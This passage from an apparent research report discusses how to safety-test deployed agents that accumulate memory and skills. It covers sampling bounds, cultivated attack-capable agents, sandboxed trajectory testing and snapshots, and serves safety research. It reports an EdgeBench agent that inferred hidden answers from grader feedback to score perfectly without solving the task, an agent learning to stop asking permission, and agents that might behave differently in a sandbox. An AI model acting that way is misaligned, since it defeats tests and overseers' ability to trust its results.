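The bound is about 1%, or 1,000 agents. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To bring the bound down to 100 agents, the company would need about 3,000 clean tests. (The formula treats each draw as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the whole.)

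This means that if 1,000 or more agents were dangerous, a clean sample would be unlikely. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that fewer than 1,000 are dangerous, because that probability also depends on what the company believed before sampling. The true number might well be zero.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the test catches every dangerous agent in the sample. A test can miss an agent that has written itself an unsafe skill, because the skill does nothing until the agent loads it, and the test may never prompt the agent to do so. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examined 21 combinations of agents and methods by which agents write their own skills. All 21 produced unsafe skills, but only 19 later retrieved them, and only 15 caused harm in a new session.

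If the test detects a dangerous agent with probability s, each random draw produces a failure with probability ps. The condition becomes (1 − ps)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so the old bound must be divided by s. A test that detects 80% of cases gives 1% ÷ 0.8 = 1.25%, or about 1,250 agents. A low-effort test that detects 20% gives 5%, so 5,000 dangerous agents would be compatible with a sample in which none failed. Doubling the detection rate halves the bound, just as doubling the number of tests would, so better elicitation can help as much as a larger sample.

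OpenAI uses the same arithmetic for conversations. In a test on 100,000 public conversations, it noted that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

Random sampling is very good at finding problems that many agents share. If 2% of the agents had installed the same faulty skill, the sample of 300 would include at least one of them 99.8% of the time. The company could then search all 100,000 agents for that skill without running more tests.

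Testing agents that share a memory gives less information than testing the same number of independent agents. Suppose the 300 sampled agents belonged to 30 firms, and all the agents in each firm used the same memory. In the extreme case, where agents within a firm behave identically, the company has tested only 30 distinct systems, and the upper bound is 9.5%. It would do better to sample 300 firms and test one agent from each.

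The bound also goes out of date, because it applies to the agents as they were on the day the company copied them. An agent that rewrites its memory every night will have done so about 90 times before the next quarterly round. The company can then retest the same 300, which shows how individual agents change, or draw a new 300, which covers more agents over time. Splitting each round between the two seems reasonable.

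### Dividing the sample by age, memory and use

With a simple random sample, most of the tests go to the most common kind of agent. In a consumer product, that is probably an agent whose owner used it a few times and then stopped. It has little adapted state, so testing it is almost the same as testing the base model again.

Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the agents into groups, or strata, and drawing a separate sample from each. As an invented example, suppose 80,000 of the 100,000 agents have small memories, 18,000 have medium and 2,000 have large. The company can test agents from each group in proportion to its size, or test the same number from each. The table shows the 95% upper bound for each group if no tested agent fails, with the corresponding number of agents in brackets.

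| Memory | Agents | Tests in proportion | Upper bound | Equal tests | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80,000 | 240 | 1.2% (990) | 100 | 3.0% (2,360) |
| Medium | 18,000 | 54 | 5.4% (970) | 100 | 3.0% (530) |
| Large | 2,000 | 6 | 39% (790) | 100 | 3.0% (60) |

If the company divides its tests in proportion to the size of each group, it learns almost nothing about the agents with large memories, because six clean tests are compatible with more than a third of that group being dangerous. With equal numbers of tests for each group, clean results would be compatible with at most about 60 of these agents being dangerous, but the result for the agents with small memories would be weaker. Equal numbers are the better choice if the company has already tested the base model thoroughly, since a small memory is less likely to make an agent behave in unexpected ways.

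Results need weighting when some groups are sampled at a higher rate than others. If five of the 100 agents with large memories failed and no others did, the raw failure rate would be 5 out of 300, or 1.7%, which would suggest about 1,700 dangerous agents. The correct estimate is 5% of the 2,000 agents with large memories, or 100.

An agent's age and memory size are not reliable guides to how much it has changed, though the operator's records make it easy to group agents by either one. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people and gave them to five models to test whether the models became more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with or flatter the user. For three of the models, the largest increase came from a memory profile distilled from the conversations: 45% for Gemini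 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the conversations themselves but not with the profile, and GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either. A short summary can therefore have more effect than the conversations it came from, but this depends on the model.

Field of use is probably the most informative way to divide the agents, because a year of work on software vulnerabilities is more likely to improve an agent's ability to attack computers than a year of planning holidays. Field of use is also the hardest to determine, since the operator has to look at what people do with their agents, and many people use one agent for everything. An operator could use rough indicators, such as which tools the agent has connected to, and put any agent that fits two groups into the riskier one.

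No one appears to have tested whether any of the three divisions predicts danger. An operator would therefore have to start by guessing which groups matter, then move tests towards the groups where it finds failures.

### When the average is the wrong number

Some harms add up across agents, so what matters is the average rate. If agents offer customers refunds without authority, cutting the average rate from 2% to 1% halves the total loss. The harm from sycophancy adds up in the same way. A small random sample can measure these averages well.

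A dangerous capability is different, because one agent able to carry out a serious cyber attack may be enough to cause serious harm. Suppose the average agent succeeds at 5% of a set of difficult attack tasks, but ten of the 100,000 succeed at 60%. Those ten raise the average by 0.0055 percentage points, too little for any practical sample to detect.

The company could look at the best score in its sample instead of the average. By the same reasoning as before, it can be 95% confident that about 99% of all agents score no higher than the best of the 300 it sampled. But this doesn't show how high the top 1% score, and those 1,000 agents are the ones the company most needs to know about.

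A statistician could estimate the top scores by fitting a curve to the 300 results and extending it. This works for river floods, where the largest flood comes from the same sort of weather as the smaller ones. It is much less convincing for agents if the most capable ones, unlike the rest, were deliberately made that way.

### Cultivated instances

A cultivated instance is an agent whose user has deliberately built up its memory and tools to make it more capable at one kind of task. Most people who do this have good reasons. A security consultant might spend months teaching an agent which methods work against which kinds of software, correcting its mistakes and saving every successful procedure as a skill. The consultant uses the agent lawfully, but it could become more capable than any agent its developer tested, and a patient criminal group could build one the same way.

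How much an agent gains from this is uncertain. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, self-written skills made agents more useful in 15 of 21 settings and raised the rate of harm on malicious tasks in 17. An agent could save an unsafe step along with a useful procedure from the same successful task. These agents learned from a limited set of tasks that no expert had chosen, so a skilled user could presumably do better.

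Suppose ten of the 100,000 agents are cultivated for attacks. If the company tests 300 agents at random, each agent has a 0.3% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%, so it includes at least one of them about 3% of the time.

To raise that to 95%, the company would have to test a share f of all agents such that (1 − f)¹⁰ = 0.05. This gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.259, or about 25,900 agents. If the test detects only 80% of the dangerous agents in the sample, the company would have to test about 32,400.

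Repeating the small sample doesn't help much. If the company drew a new random sample of 300 every quarter, it would have about an 11% chance of including at least one of the ten within a year, and it would need about 25 years to reach a 95% chance.

The clean result from 300 tests is still correct, since ten dangerous agents is well below its upper bound of 1,000. But that bound, 1% of agents, is not evidence that no dangerous agent exists.

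### Choosing agents by risk signals

If agents with some measurable sign are more likely to be cultivated, the company can test more of those agents instead of choosing at random.

Suppose a signal flags 1,000 of the 100,000 agents, including eight of the ten cultivated ones. If the company tests 300 of the flagged agents at random, each has a 30% chance of being tested, and the chance of including at least one of the eight is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. When the company chose 300 at random from all 100,000 agents, the chance of including a cultivated one was 3%.

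That signal is hypothetical, and much better than any that researchers have published for this purpose. OpenAI has described a real signal for a different problem. It had AI models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood was getting worse, and found that conversations with those signs were about twice as likely to contain violations of the rules OpenAI sets for its models' behaviour. A signal that doubled the chance of finding a cultivated agent would raise that chance from 3% to about 6%. Like complaints, mood would be a poor guide to capability.

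In a more promising approach, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues studied agents that do many unrelated tasks, where memories from earlier tasks can affect later ones (*Remembering More, Risking More*, 2026). They report that the resulting risk can be detected from what the agent has retrieved from memory, before it writes anything, and that a monitor using those retrieved memories catches a high share of cases. An operator could use such a monitor to decide which agents to test. However, like Anthropic's internal monitors, it looks for unsafe behaviour, so it might miss an agent that had only become more capable.

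Signals for capability would have to be more closely tied to the work an agent does. The company could look for agents that have security tools and finish difficult technical tasks unusually often. This search would flag agents belonging to many honest professionals, so a flag should lead to a test and not to a penalty.

Some of the tests should stay random even if the signal is good. If the company tested only flagged agents, it would never learn what the signal misses. With 200 tests on flagged agents and 100 on random ones, the chance of including one of the eight falls from 94% to about 83%, but the company keeps an upper bound of about 3% for all its agents. That trade-off seems worthwhile, because a signal chosen today is a guess about how people will use agents next year.

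### Limiting what an agent can accumulate

The developer could also make extreme agents rarer by restricting how far any agent can move from its starting point. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) suggests that agents label, quarantine or expire new memories before reusing them. This is a defence against planted memories, but an expiry date would also limit how much an agent could build up over a year. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a similar approach called gated adaptation, in which an agent would accumulate experience only while testers can still predict its behaviour. They also suggest automatic controls that pause or undo learning when a monitor finds that an agent is becoming unpredictable.

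Limits on how agents can change themselves would make a sample more informative, because the agents outside it would be more like the ones inside. They would also take away some of what people pay for. Wang and colleagues tested a simple limit by instructing OpenClaw agents to be careful about changing their own memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. The success rate of malicious changes fell from 87% to 5%. But the agents also went from accepting every legitimate change, such as noting a refund policy, to accepting between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. Owners might have approved more of these changes if the agents had asked, so the loss may be smaller in practice. Even so, the agents could not tell good changes from bad ones and made fewer of both.

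A limit on memory would not stop an owner from supplying the same material again in each session, and a context window of a million tokens holds a great deal of it. Tools and skills need their own limits. A customer who has spent a year training an agent for lawful work would also have good reason to object if the developer deleted what the agent had learned, or to move to a competitor that didn't.

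### Building a cultivated agent in order to test it

A developer could try to build a highly capable agent itself instead of searching for the most capable one among its customers' agents. It would give security experts several weeks to develop an agent's memory and skills as a determined user would, and then run the dangerous-capability tests. This extends the elicitation that good testers already do before a release. It requires no customer data, and it can be done before customers have had time to do the same.

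The main weakness is that the developer's experts are a small group competing with everybody else. Suppose five experts and ten users each build an agent, with equal skill and effort. The best agent is equally likely to be any of the fifteen, so the chance that the developer has it is 5/15, or 33%. In general, if the developer builds k agents and users build m, the chance is k/(k + m). To have a 95% chance against the same ten users, the developer would need to build 190 agents.

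No developer will do that, but it can improve its odds by using better experts than most users have, giving them more time, and letting them see inside the system. It can also add a safety margin to the results. None of this would help much against users with better data, such as the pharmaceutical company in Wilf-Townsend's example.

Researchers already build adapted states for their experiments, though much simpler ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gave models a one-paragraph profile of an imaginary user and tested them for sycophancy. *MemEvoBench* (2026) used sets of memories written to resemble those of an agent that had gone wrong, and found substantially fewer unsafe responses without them. Artificial material may understate the effect of real use. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Jain and colleagues found that an artificial conversation raised sycophancy by 9%, while a profile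 of a real user raised it by 45%. But the conversations weren't meant to imitate particular people, so a more careful imitation might come closer to the effect of real use.

For dangerous capabilities, building cultivated agents looks like a better use of experts' time than random sampling. Ten expert tests on cultivated agents would probably reveal more about the worst case than ten on randomly chosen ones, most of which would belong to people who had never asked their agent about security. Random sampling is still the better way to learn how ordinary agents behave.

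### Has anyone sampled real users' agents?

No developer or government institute appears to have published safety tests on a sample of its users' real adapted agents. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the closest practice at a developer. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes recent conversations with the previous model, removes the last answer from each, and has the new model write another. It has analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 this way.

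In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues draw users' messages uniformly at random and keep the conversation up to each one. An AI grader then checks the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is good for rare behaviours, but the forecast for one kind of cheating by GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

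This method samples conversations, not agents. It measures how often a new model misbehaves across everybody's use, an average that random sampling estimates well. OpenAI acknowledges that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and that tests aimed at rare risks are still needed. A cultivated agent that sent 100 messages a day among millions of others would barely appear in the sample.

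OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, requests through the programming interface, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files, all for good privacy or technical reasons. This matters because someone building up an agent for serious technical work would probably use one of the excluded services. For one agentic test, OpenAI did use 120,000 records of its own employees' work with coding agents, which avoids the customer privacy problem but covers only people who work at OpenAI.

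Among academic studies, the one by Jain and colleagues comes closest to sampling adapted states, because they tested models with context that real people had built up. They recruited students at American colleges, paid them $75 each, and had them use a chatbot made for the study. More than 500 people filled in the screening survey, the team invited 80, and 38 remained at the end. Even in this small and fairly uniform group, the heaviest user produced about 26 times as much text as the lightest. The tests measured sycophancy, not dangerous capabilities.

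### What privacy leaves out of the sample

Testing a customer's agent means copying a record of that person's life or work. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users, who requested their data under European privacy law and donated it to the study. Of the memories, 28% contained personal data as the law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of the participants. ChatGPT had stored 96% of the memories without a detectable request from the user, so many people who agreed to let someone test a copy of their agent might not know what was in it.

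Removing names would not solve this. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella found names in 14.6% of another set of memories, locations in 4.2% and family details in 3.7%. He points out that such details accumulate for each user. A city, an employer and the ages of two children in the same file may be enough to identify someone.

An operator could reduce the intrusion by running automated tests inside the customer's own account and keeping only the result, as Microsoft does with fine-tuned models. But when an agent fails, somebody has to find out why, which will usually mean reading its memories.

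Asking for consent also limits what a sample can show. Suppose 40,000 of the 100,000 customers agree to testing. If 300 of their agents pass, the upper bound is 1% of 40,000, or about 400 agents, and the result gives no information about the other 60,000. If nine of the ten cultivated agents belonged to people who had refused, even testing all 40,000 would miss those nine. A developer could make testing a condition of service, perhaps only for agents with powerful tools, but some customers would then leave. Dash and colleagues show that users can instead obtain their own data and give it to researchers. However, these donors are volunteers, and people with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer.

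### Agents on their owners' computers

Hosted agents can be sampled from a complete list. OpenClaw agents, however, run on their owners' computers, and no company holds the files that make each one different. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of more than 220,000 deployed instances, but nobody could draw a random sample of 300 from them, because nobody has a complete list or the right to access the machines.

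When an OpenClaw agent uses a rented model, it sends the contents of its memory and identity files to the model's provider at the start of each session, because the model has to read them. The provider could in principle search this traffic for signs of a cultivated agent. It would see much less of the agent's tools, since scripts in the skills folder can run on the owner's computer without the model examining them. The provider would also face the same privacy limits as before, and owners can switch to another provider's model.

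Even that partial view disappears with an open model. All four models in the Moltbook experiment had openly available weights, so an owner with enough computing power could run both the agent and the model at home, and the agent would then get only the tests its owner chose to run.

Developers of agent software could supply a test kit for owners to run, and some careful owners would use it. It might catch planted memories and faulty skills, which owners would want to know about. But clean results from volunteers are not evidence about other owners' agents, and an owner who wanted a dangerous agent would have no reason to send in the result. For agents whose results it never receives, a developer can act only before release, by building cultivated agents itself with the same public skills that owners can install and treating the results as a forecast of the agents some owners will eventually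 have.

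## Rehearsing deployment in a sandbox: the trajectory proposal of 2026

A developer that builds a few cultivated agents before release learns how capable an agent can become with expert help, but not how ordinary agents change over months of use. To study those changes, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed in May 2026 that developers put many copies of a system through simulated months of use and test each copy several times during that period. Because nobody can test each of the 100,000 hosted agents after every change, testers would instead study trajectories, meaning how a system's behaviour changes as it learns. The paper sets out an argument and a plan but reports no experiments.

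### Mapping and forecasting

The proposal has two goals. The first is to map the behaviours a system can reach and estimate how likely each one is. A developer would want to know how often typical use leads to dangerous behaviour, how hard an attacker would have to work to cause it, and whether the system's abilities level off or keep growing. The second is to forecast how one deployed instance will change from its current state.

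Pacchiardi and colleagues consider mapping more important for harm from ordinary use, because the developer can learn before release how common the problem will be. Forecasting matters more against attackers, who may choose a history that the developer never simulated, so the operator has to notice where that particular instance is heading.

### One agent's history, step by step

After each session, the system's internal state z changes according to an update rule U (this version counts sessions and ignores the turns within them):

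zₙ₊₁ = U(zₙ, xₙ, yₙ, rₙ)

Here x is the input, y is the system's output and r is the feedback it receives. Suppose a customer asks the hosted coding agent to check a server for a known flaw (x). The agent writes a script that fails (y), and the server returns an error message (r). The agent then stores a note about what went wrong, so its state has changed when the next request arrives.

A state can include thousands of notes or billions of weights, and systems may store them differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise the state as a behavioural profile, b, made up of capabilities and propensities. They compare this to psychology, which describes people by their traits rather than by listing their genes and experiences.

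The table follows one agent through 30 sessions of lawful security work. The figures are invented, and the profile has only two numbers.

| Sessions completed | Latest lesson stored | Exploit tasks solved | Harmful requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20% | 2% |
| 10 | Check a program's version before choosing an attack | 24% | 2% |
| 20 | Don't ask this customer for permission again | 26% | 9% |
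| 30 | A procedure that combines several weaknesses | 41% | 9% |

If the developer's limit were 40% of exploit tasks, the agent would pass at release and after 10 and 20 sessions, then fail after 30. The first three scores rise slowly, so extending their trend would not predict the jump.

Like tools and permissions, the particular facts that the system has stored are not part of the profile. If the customer gave the agent an administrator's password in session 25, neither number would change, so an operator would have to track passwords separately.

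### Inside the sandbox

The sandbox is a closed test environment in which a system can go on learning. A tester would use it as follows:

1. Start many copies of the system in the state in which the developer plans to release it.
2. Give each copy a long series of inputs over many sessions.
3. Return feedback on its outputs, using fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection.
4. Let it learn through every mechanism it will have in use.
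5. At regular intervals, suspend learning, test capabilities and propensities, and then resume.

If learning is suspended during the tests, the system can't learn from them, which avoids the problem Barez described with CodeBot. The system could still recognise that it is in a sandbox, and Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system that chooses its own tasks might then choose different ones.

The inputs can come from testers, which suits deliberate attacks, from simulated users who react to what the system does, or from the system itself, if it can choose its own next task. Simulated users matter most for predicting ordinary use, because an agent's behaviour affects what people ask it next, but they are also the easiest part to get wrong. Jain and colleagues found that an artificial conversation raised one model's sycophancy far less than a profile of a real user did, so a sandbox with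 unrealistic users could make a system look more stable than it is.

### Training a monitor on the records

The records from the sandbox would serve as training data for a monitor, a program that forecasts an instance's profile. Each training example combines the state at one test, the inputs that followed, and the profile at a later test. The agent in the table was tested four times, which gives six pairs of an earlier and a later test. A thousand such histories would give 6,000 examples, though examples from the same history overlap and provide less information than independent ones.

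The monitor has to predict only the later scores, not the exact contents of a memory. Its probabilities should also be calibrated, so that about 10% of instances given a 10% chance of crossing a limit do cross it. Pacchiardi and colleagues want the monitor to raise an alarm when an instance becomes harder to predict or when its inputs look like an attack.

The proposal cites one working example, a statistical model that Eric Bigelow and colleagues built in 2025 to predict a language model's behaviour as evidence accumulates in its context window. Forecasting over weeks is harder because the operator doesn't know what the customer will ask next month, which depends partly on how the agent behaves in the meantime.

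### When small differences grow

A monitor can work only if similar states usually have similar futures. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, they don't. A small gap δ between two states grows to roughly δe^(λn) after n steps, where λ is the system's Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby paths separate. On a scale where 1 is a gap as large as the whole range of behaviour, forecasts become useless after about

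n = ln(1/δ) / λ

steps. Suppose λ is 0.1 per session and an operator knows an agent's state to within 0.001. The forecast lasts about 69 sessions. Measuring the state ten times as precisely extends it to only 92.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think small differences could grow in learning systems, because the operations that combine tokens, manage memories and update weights are all strongly nonlinear. Randomness wouldn't remove the problem, since this can happen in random systems too.

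The evidence so far concerns how models produce text, not how agents change over months. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that tiny rounding errors in computer arithmetic can grow as they pass through a model's layers, although under some conditions they left the output exactly the same. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compared two runs of a reasoning model after a slight change to its internal state. At first the model chose the same tokens in both runs, and the gap between its internal states sometimes shrank, so a test soon after the change would have missed the effect. Later the model chose a different token in one run, and the runs quickly diverged.

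Neither result gives a forecasting horizon for an adapted agent. *Chaos in reason* could not provide a reliable overall exponent, and the November 2026 review *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists the exponent for text generation as unmeasured. Two runs can also reach the same answer in different words, so a difference in wording need not change the agent's profile.

### When there is more than one place to end up

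The second obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into. Suppose an agent stores an early note that its owner dislikes being asked for permission. It asks less often, gets no complaints and keeps the note. Another copy deletes an important file in its first week, its owner complains, and from then on it always asks. Both habits could last for years, and watching one copy would not reveal the other's habit.

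Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics with copies of themselves and with one another. In debates with its own copies, each model settled into characteristic behaviour regardless of the topic. Some models also pulled others towards their own habits. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This could be a problem for the sandbox, because a tester would probably use a language model to play the users. The agent might then pick up habits from the simulated user that it would not pick up from real customers.

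Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a single example can prove that either obstacle exists. If two nearly identical histories end far apart, the system is sensitive to small differences, and if one history settles into a new pattern, the system has another attractor. Ruling out either obstacle would require knowing every state the system could enter, including those the sandbox never produced.

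If a tester simulates 1,000 histories and all of them end safely, the same arithmetic as for random samples of agents gives a 95% upper bound on unsafe endings of about 0.3%, or 300 of the 100,000 agents. This bound holds only if the simulated histories resemble the real ones, and it doesn't cover what an attacker could achieve with a history the tester didn't think of.

A single example is also weaker proof in practice than in theory, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies given identical inputs may diverge by chance. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) warns that an apparently stable pattern may come from this randomness or from the wording of the prompt. A tester would need to run each history several times and check that results differ more between histories than between repeats of the same history.

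### EdgeBench and the learning curve

Despite these obstacles, one study found that learning can be very regular on average. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, gave five leading models 134 long tasks in areas such as science, software, mathematics and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Each model had three 12-hour attempts at each task and could submit work, receive feedback and try again. The study covered about 38,000 hours of interaction.

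The average score followed a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢ𝒹/t)^β)

S(t) is the best score reached by hour t, Sₘₐₓ is the ceiling, tₘᵢ𝒹 is when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β controls how steep the curve is. The mean R² was 0.998, so the curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average score over time.

Fitting the formula to the published scores of Claude Opus 4.8 at 2, 4 and 8 hours gives a ceiling of about 54.3 points, a midpoint of about 0.83 hours and a β of about 1.06. The fitted curve gives 51.3 at 12 hours, which matches the published score.

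| Length of test | Published score | Fitted curve | Share of 12-hour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | – | 29.8 | 58% |
| 2 hours | 39.0 | 39.0 | 76% |
| 4 hours | 45.7 | 45.7 | 89% |
| 8 hours | 49.8 | 49.8 | 97% |
| 12 hours | 51.3 | 51.3 | 100% |

The formula's denominator is 1.394 at two hours and 1.059 at 12 hours, so a two-hour score would have to be multiplied by their ratio, about 1.32, to give the 12-hour score. For the other four models, the published 12-hour scores were 32% to 44% higher than the two-hour scores. If a dangerous capability grew in the same way and the developer's limit were 45 points, Opus 4.8 would pass a two-hour test and fail a four-hour one.

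Running several short tests would not close the gap. On 17 of the tasks, Zhu and colleagues compared one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six two-hour runs that each started from scratch. The continuous run scored higher, 43.0 against 36.1, because the agent could build on what it had already learned.

Zhu and colleagues explain the curve by dividing each task's score into many small units and assuming that each unit earned helps the agent earn others. The share x of the attainable score earned so far then grows at a rate of βx(1 − x) with respect to the logarithm of time. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow near the end because little remains to be earned. The logarithm follows if each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching the agent has to do. The explanation is plausible, but three other S-shaped curves fit the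 data almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points against 0.39 for this one.

The R² is also less impressive than it looks. A best-so-far score can never fall, and averaging hundreds of runs smooths out the jumps, so some S-shaped curve should fit well. Forecasting is a stricter test, and when Zhu and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point. But most of the learning had happened by then, and Opus 4.8 gained only about three points between hours 6 and 12.

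### Does a predictable average help with one agent?

A smooth average can hide abrupt changes in every individual agent. Suppose 100 agents each learn a dangerous skill in a single jump, from a score of 0 to 100, one agent per day for 100 days. The average score rises by one point a day, so a straight line predicts it perfectly. But on day 50, half the agents score 100 and half score 0, so an operator who used the average of 50 to forecast any one agent's score would be wrong by 50 points.

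Progress on individual EdgeBench tasks often looked like this, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and some reversals. In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from raw detector data. Its best score rose from 52.3 after about four hours to 59.7 an hour later, mainly because it had worked out how to calibrate its model of the source. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved the best score. The curve's error fell steadily as Zhu and colleagues averaged over more tasks, and they describe the curve's pattern as a property of the whole collection.

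Dangerous capabilities may be among the harder ones to predict. The theory behind the curve doesn't hold when a task has a bottleneck, and a cyber attack often has several, since an agent that can't get past the first defence can't continue. An agent could score zero for months and then succeed soon after learning one missing step.

The benchmark also differs from deployment. Each agent worked on one problem for at most 72 hours and received clear scores, while a customer's agent may work for a year on many problems with little feedback. Because the curve records the best score so far, it can't show an agent getting worse.

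The average is still useful for planning tests. Developers can use it to estimate roughly how much a short test understates the result of a longer one, and set a safety margin from that estimate instead of guessing. It is also a baseline for monitors, since a monitor that forecasts individual agents no better than the average curve adds nothing. But the curve would have to be measured again for each new base model, because on 18 of the tasks, the points a model gained in two hours rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

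### Objections and replies

Pacchiardi and colleagues answer five objections to their proposal, including that developers already explore what a system could become by fine-tuning it, attacking it and drawing out its best performance before release. They reply that the aim is similar, but current practice ignores information about how a particular system will be used. This reply is only partly convincing, because testers may find the worst case sooner with a few cultivated agents than with thousands of simulated histories.

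Another objection is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both chaos and multiple attractors. The 2026 proposal accepts that this may be true and says that only experiments on today's systems can settle it. That is a good reason to start the research, but it doesn't justify relying on a monitor's forecasts before the results are in.

They give shorter replies to the remaining three:

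- **Users can already build agents that no developer has tested.** They agree, and see trajectory testing as part of the answer.
- **Output filters are enough.** Filters will still block plainly harmful answers, but may miss new abilities or catch them too late.
- **Older methods test a system after every learning step.** As with medical devices, they accept this only for systems with well-defined tasks.

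### Designing systems that testers can predict

Developers could also make the obstacles less likely by choosing how their systems learn. They could use a contractive update rule, which moves two copies in different states closer together when they receive the same inputs. If each session shrank the gap between them by 10%, about 4% of the original gap would remain after 30 sessions (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). An expiry date on memories would have roughly this effect. But useful lessons from old work would also fade.

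A developer can also choose what drives a system that sets its own tasks. A system that seeks novelty will visit states that a tester would otherwise miss, but small differences in its experience will have larger effects. One that avoids surprises is steadier but may settle into a pattern that is hard to leave.

Gated adaptation, their limit on accumulated experience, would tie learning to the monitor's range. In the example with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1, an agent could go at most 69 sessions before another full test. A gate can also be too strict. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) points out that a gate that accepts no updates will have a perfect safety record while the system learns nothing. It recommends counting the useful updates a gate rejects as well as the harmful ones it accepts. The OpenClaw agents that Wang and colleagues told to guard their own files had this problem,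 since they rejected most legitimate changes too.

Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term "circuit-breakers" for their automatic controls that pause or undo learning. Undoing learning requires saved versions of the model. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, recommends treating a model's checkpoints as evolving rather than fixed. A developer who followed that advice would still have to keep the old checkpoints to be able to undo learning.

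Following the proposal would be voluntary. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect market and reputational pressure to persuade some developers to adopt it, but not all, and they leave its link to regulation for later work.

### What others have built since

Nobody appears to have built the whole proposal, with dangerous-capability tests in the sandbox and a monitor trained on the results. Several groups have built parts of it, mostly to measure how well agents learn.

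In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a procedure close to the sandbox's cycle of learning and testing. They gave sequences of 100 tasks to eight kinds of agent with memory or skills, and repeated one probe task every six to twelve tasks. The agents did not learn from the probe, so a change in its score reflected their experience on the other tasks. Most of those tasks were likely to help with the probe in some sequences and to interfere with it in others.

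After a short warm-up with helpful tasks, one agent that looks up its past work scored lower on coding probes than it had when warmed up. The average drop was about 5 points in the helpful sequences and about 16 in the interfering ones. Four of the eight agents did worse at coding overall than the same model with no memory. In a preliminary study on another benchmark, changing only the order of the tasks changed which agents ranked highest. If safety depends on order in the same way, a developer who tests one simulated history per agent could draw the wrong conclusion about which design is safer.

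*ContinualDrive* (2026) tries to distinguish such effects from chance. It compares successive updates of a self-driving planner with the version originally deployed, which provides a fixed baseline that comparisons between consecutive updates lack. It counts the driving situations that got worse and repeats the training with a different random seed.

Other projects provide tools for this kind of testing. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) puts systems through ordered sequences of problems in which the environment changes partway through. *ScienceClaw* (2026) freezes a self-improving research agent at each evaluation point, clears its temporary state, and tests the frozen copy on new problems and on ones it has already learned. *SCLATE* (2026) provides software for running agents over many sessions. It preserves their state through restarts and records whether the scaffold or the memory made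 each call to the model.

In an early version of one EdgeBench fluid-dynamics task, an agent made more than 400 submissions and used the reported errors to work out the hidden answers. It scored a perfect 1.000 without solving the problem, while the best physics-based solution scored 0.165. Zhu and colleagues revised or dropped the affected tasks. They also score each agent's work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the results. A safety sandbox would need the same separation between the feedback an agent learns from and the tests it has to pass.

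A developer could combine these pieces now for agents that learn through memory. It could add a short dangerous-capability test at each point where ScienceClaw freezes its agent, run every history several times, and check whether a monitor predicts the next score better than repeating the last one does. If the monitor failed to do so over ten simulated sessions, the developer would have little reason to trust its forecast for a customer's agent over a year.

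## Saving and replaying the state of a deployed agent

A developer can test a snapshot of an agent that a customer has used for months instead of simulating that use. The result applies only to that agent on the day of the snapshot, but it doesn't depend on guesses about how people would have used it. Copying the agent is the hard part, because its behaviour depends on much more than its memory file.

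### What a snapshot has to hold

Chen and colleagues list the places where an agent's past can persist and affect what it does later. They count weights, memory, tools, skills and workflows as parts of the agent, and treat the files, messages and web pages it works with as a separate environment. The table applies their list to the hosted coding agent. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a base model.

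| Part | What to save | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, adapters, temperature and other settings | A different model reads the same notes |
| Memory store | Every entry, with its source and date | The agent may confuse its owner's wishes with claims from a web page |
| Retrieval index | The index and the ranking rules | The same request brings up different notes |
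| Skills | Code, instructions, versions and dependencies | Saved procedures fail or do something else |
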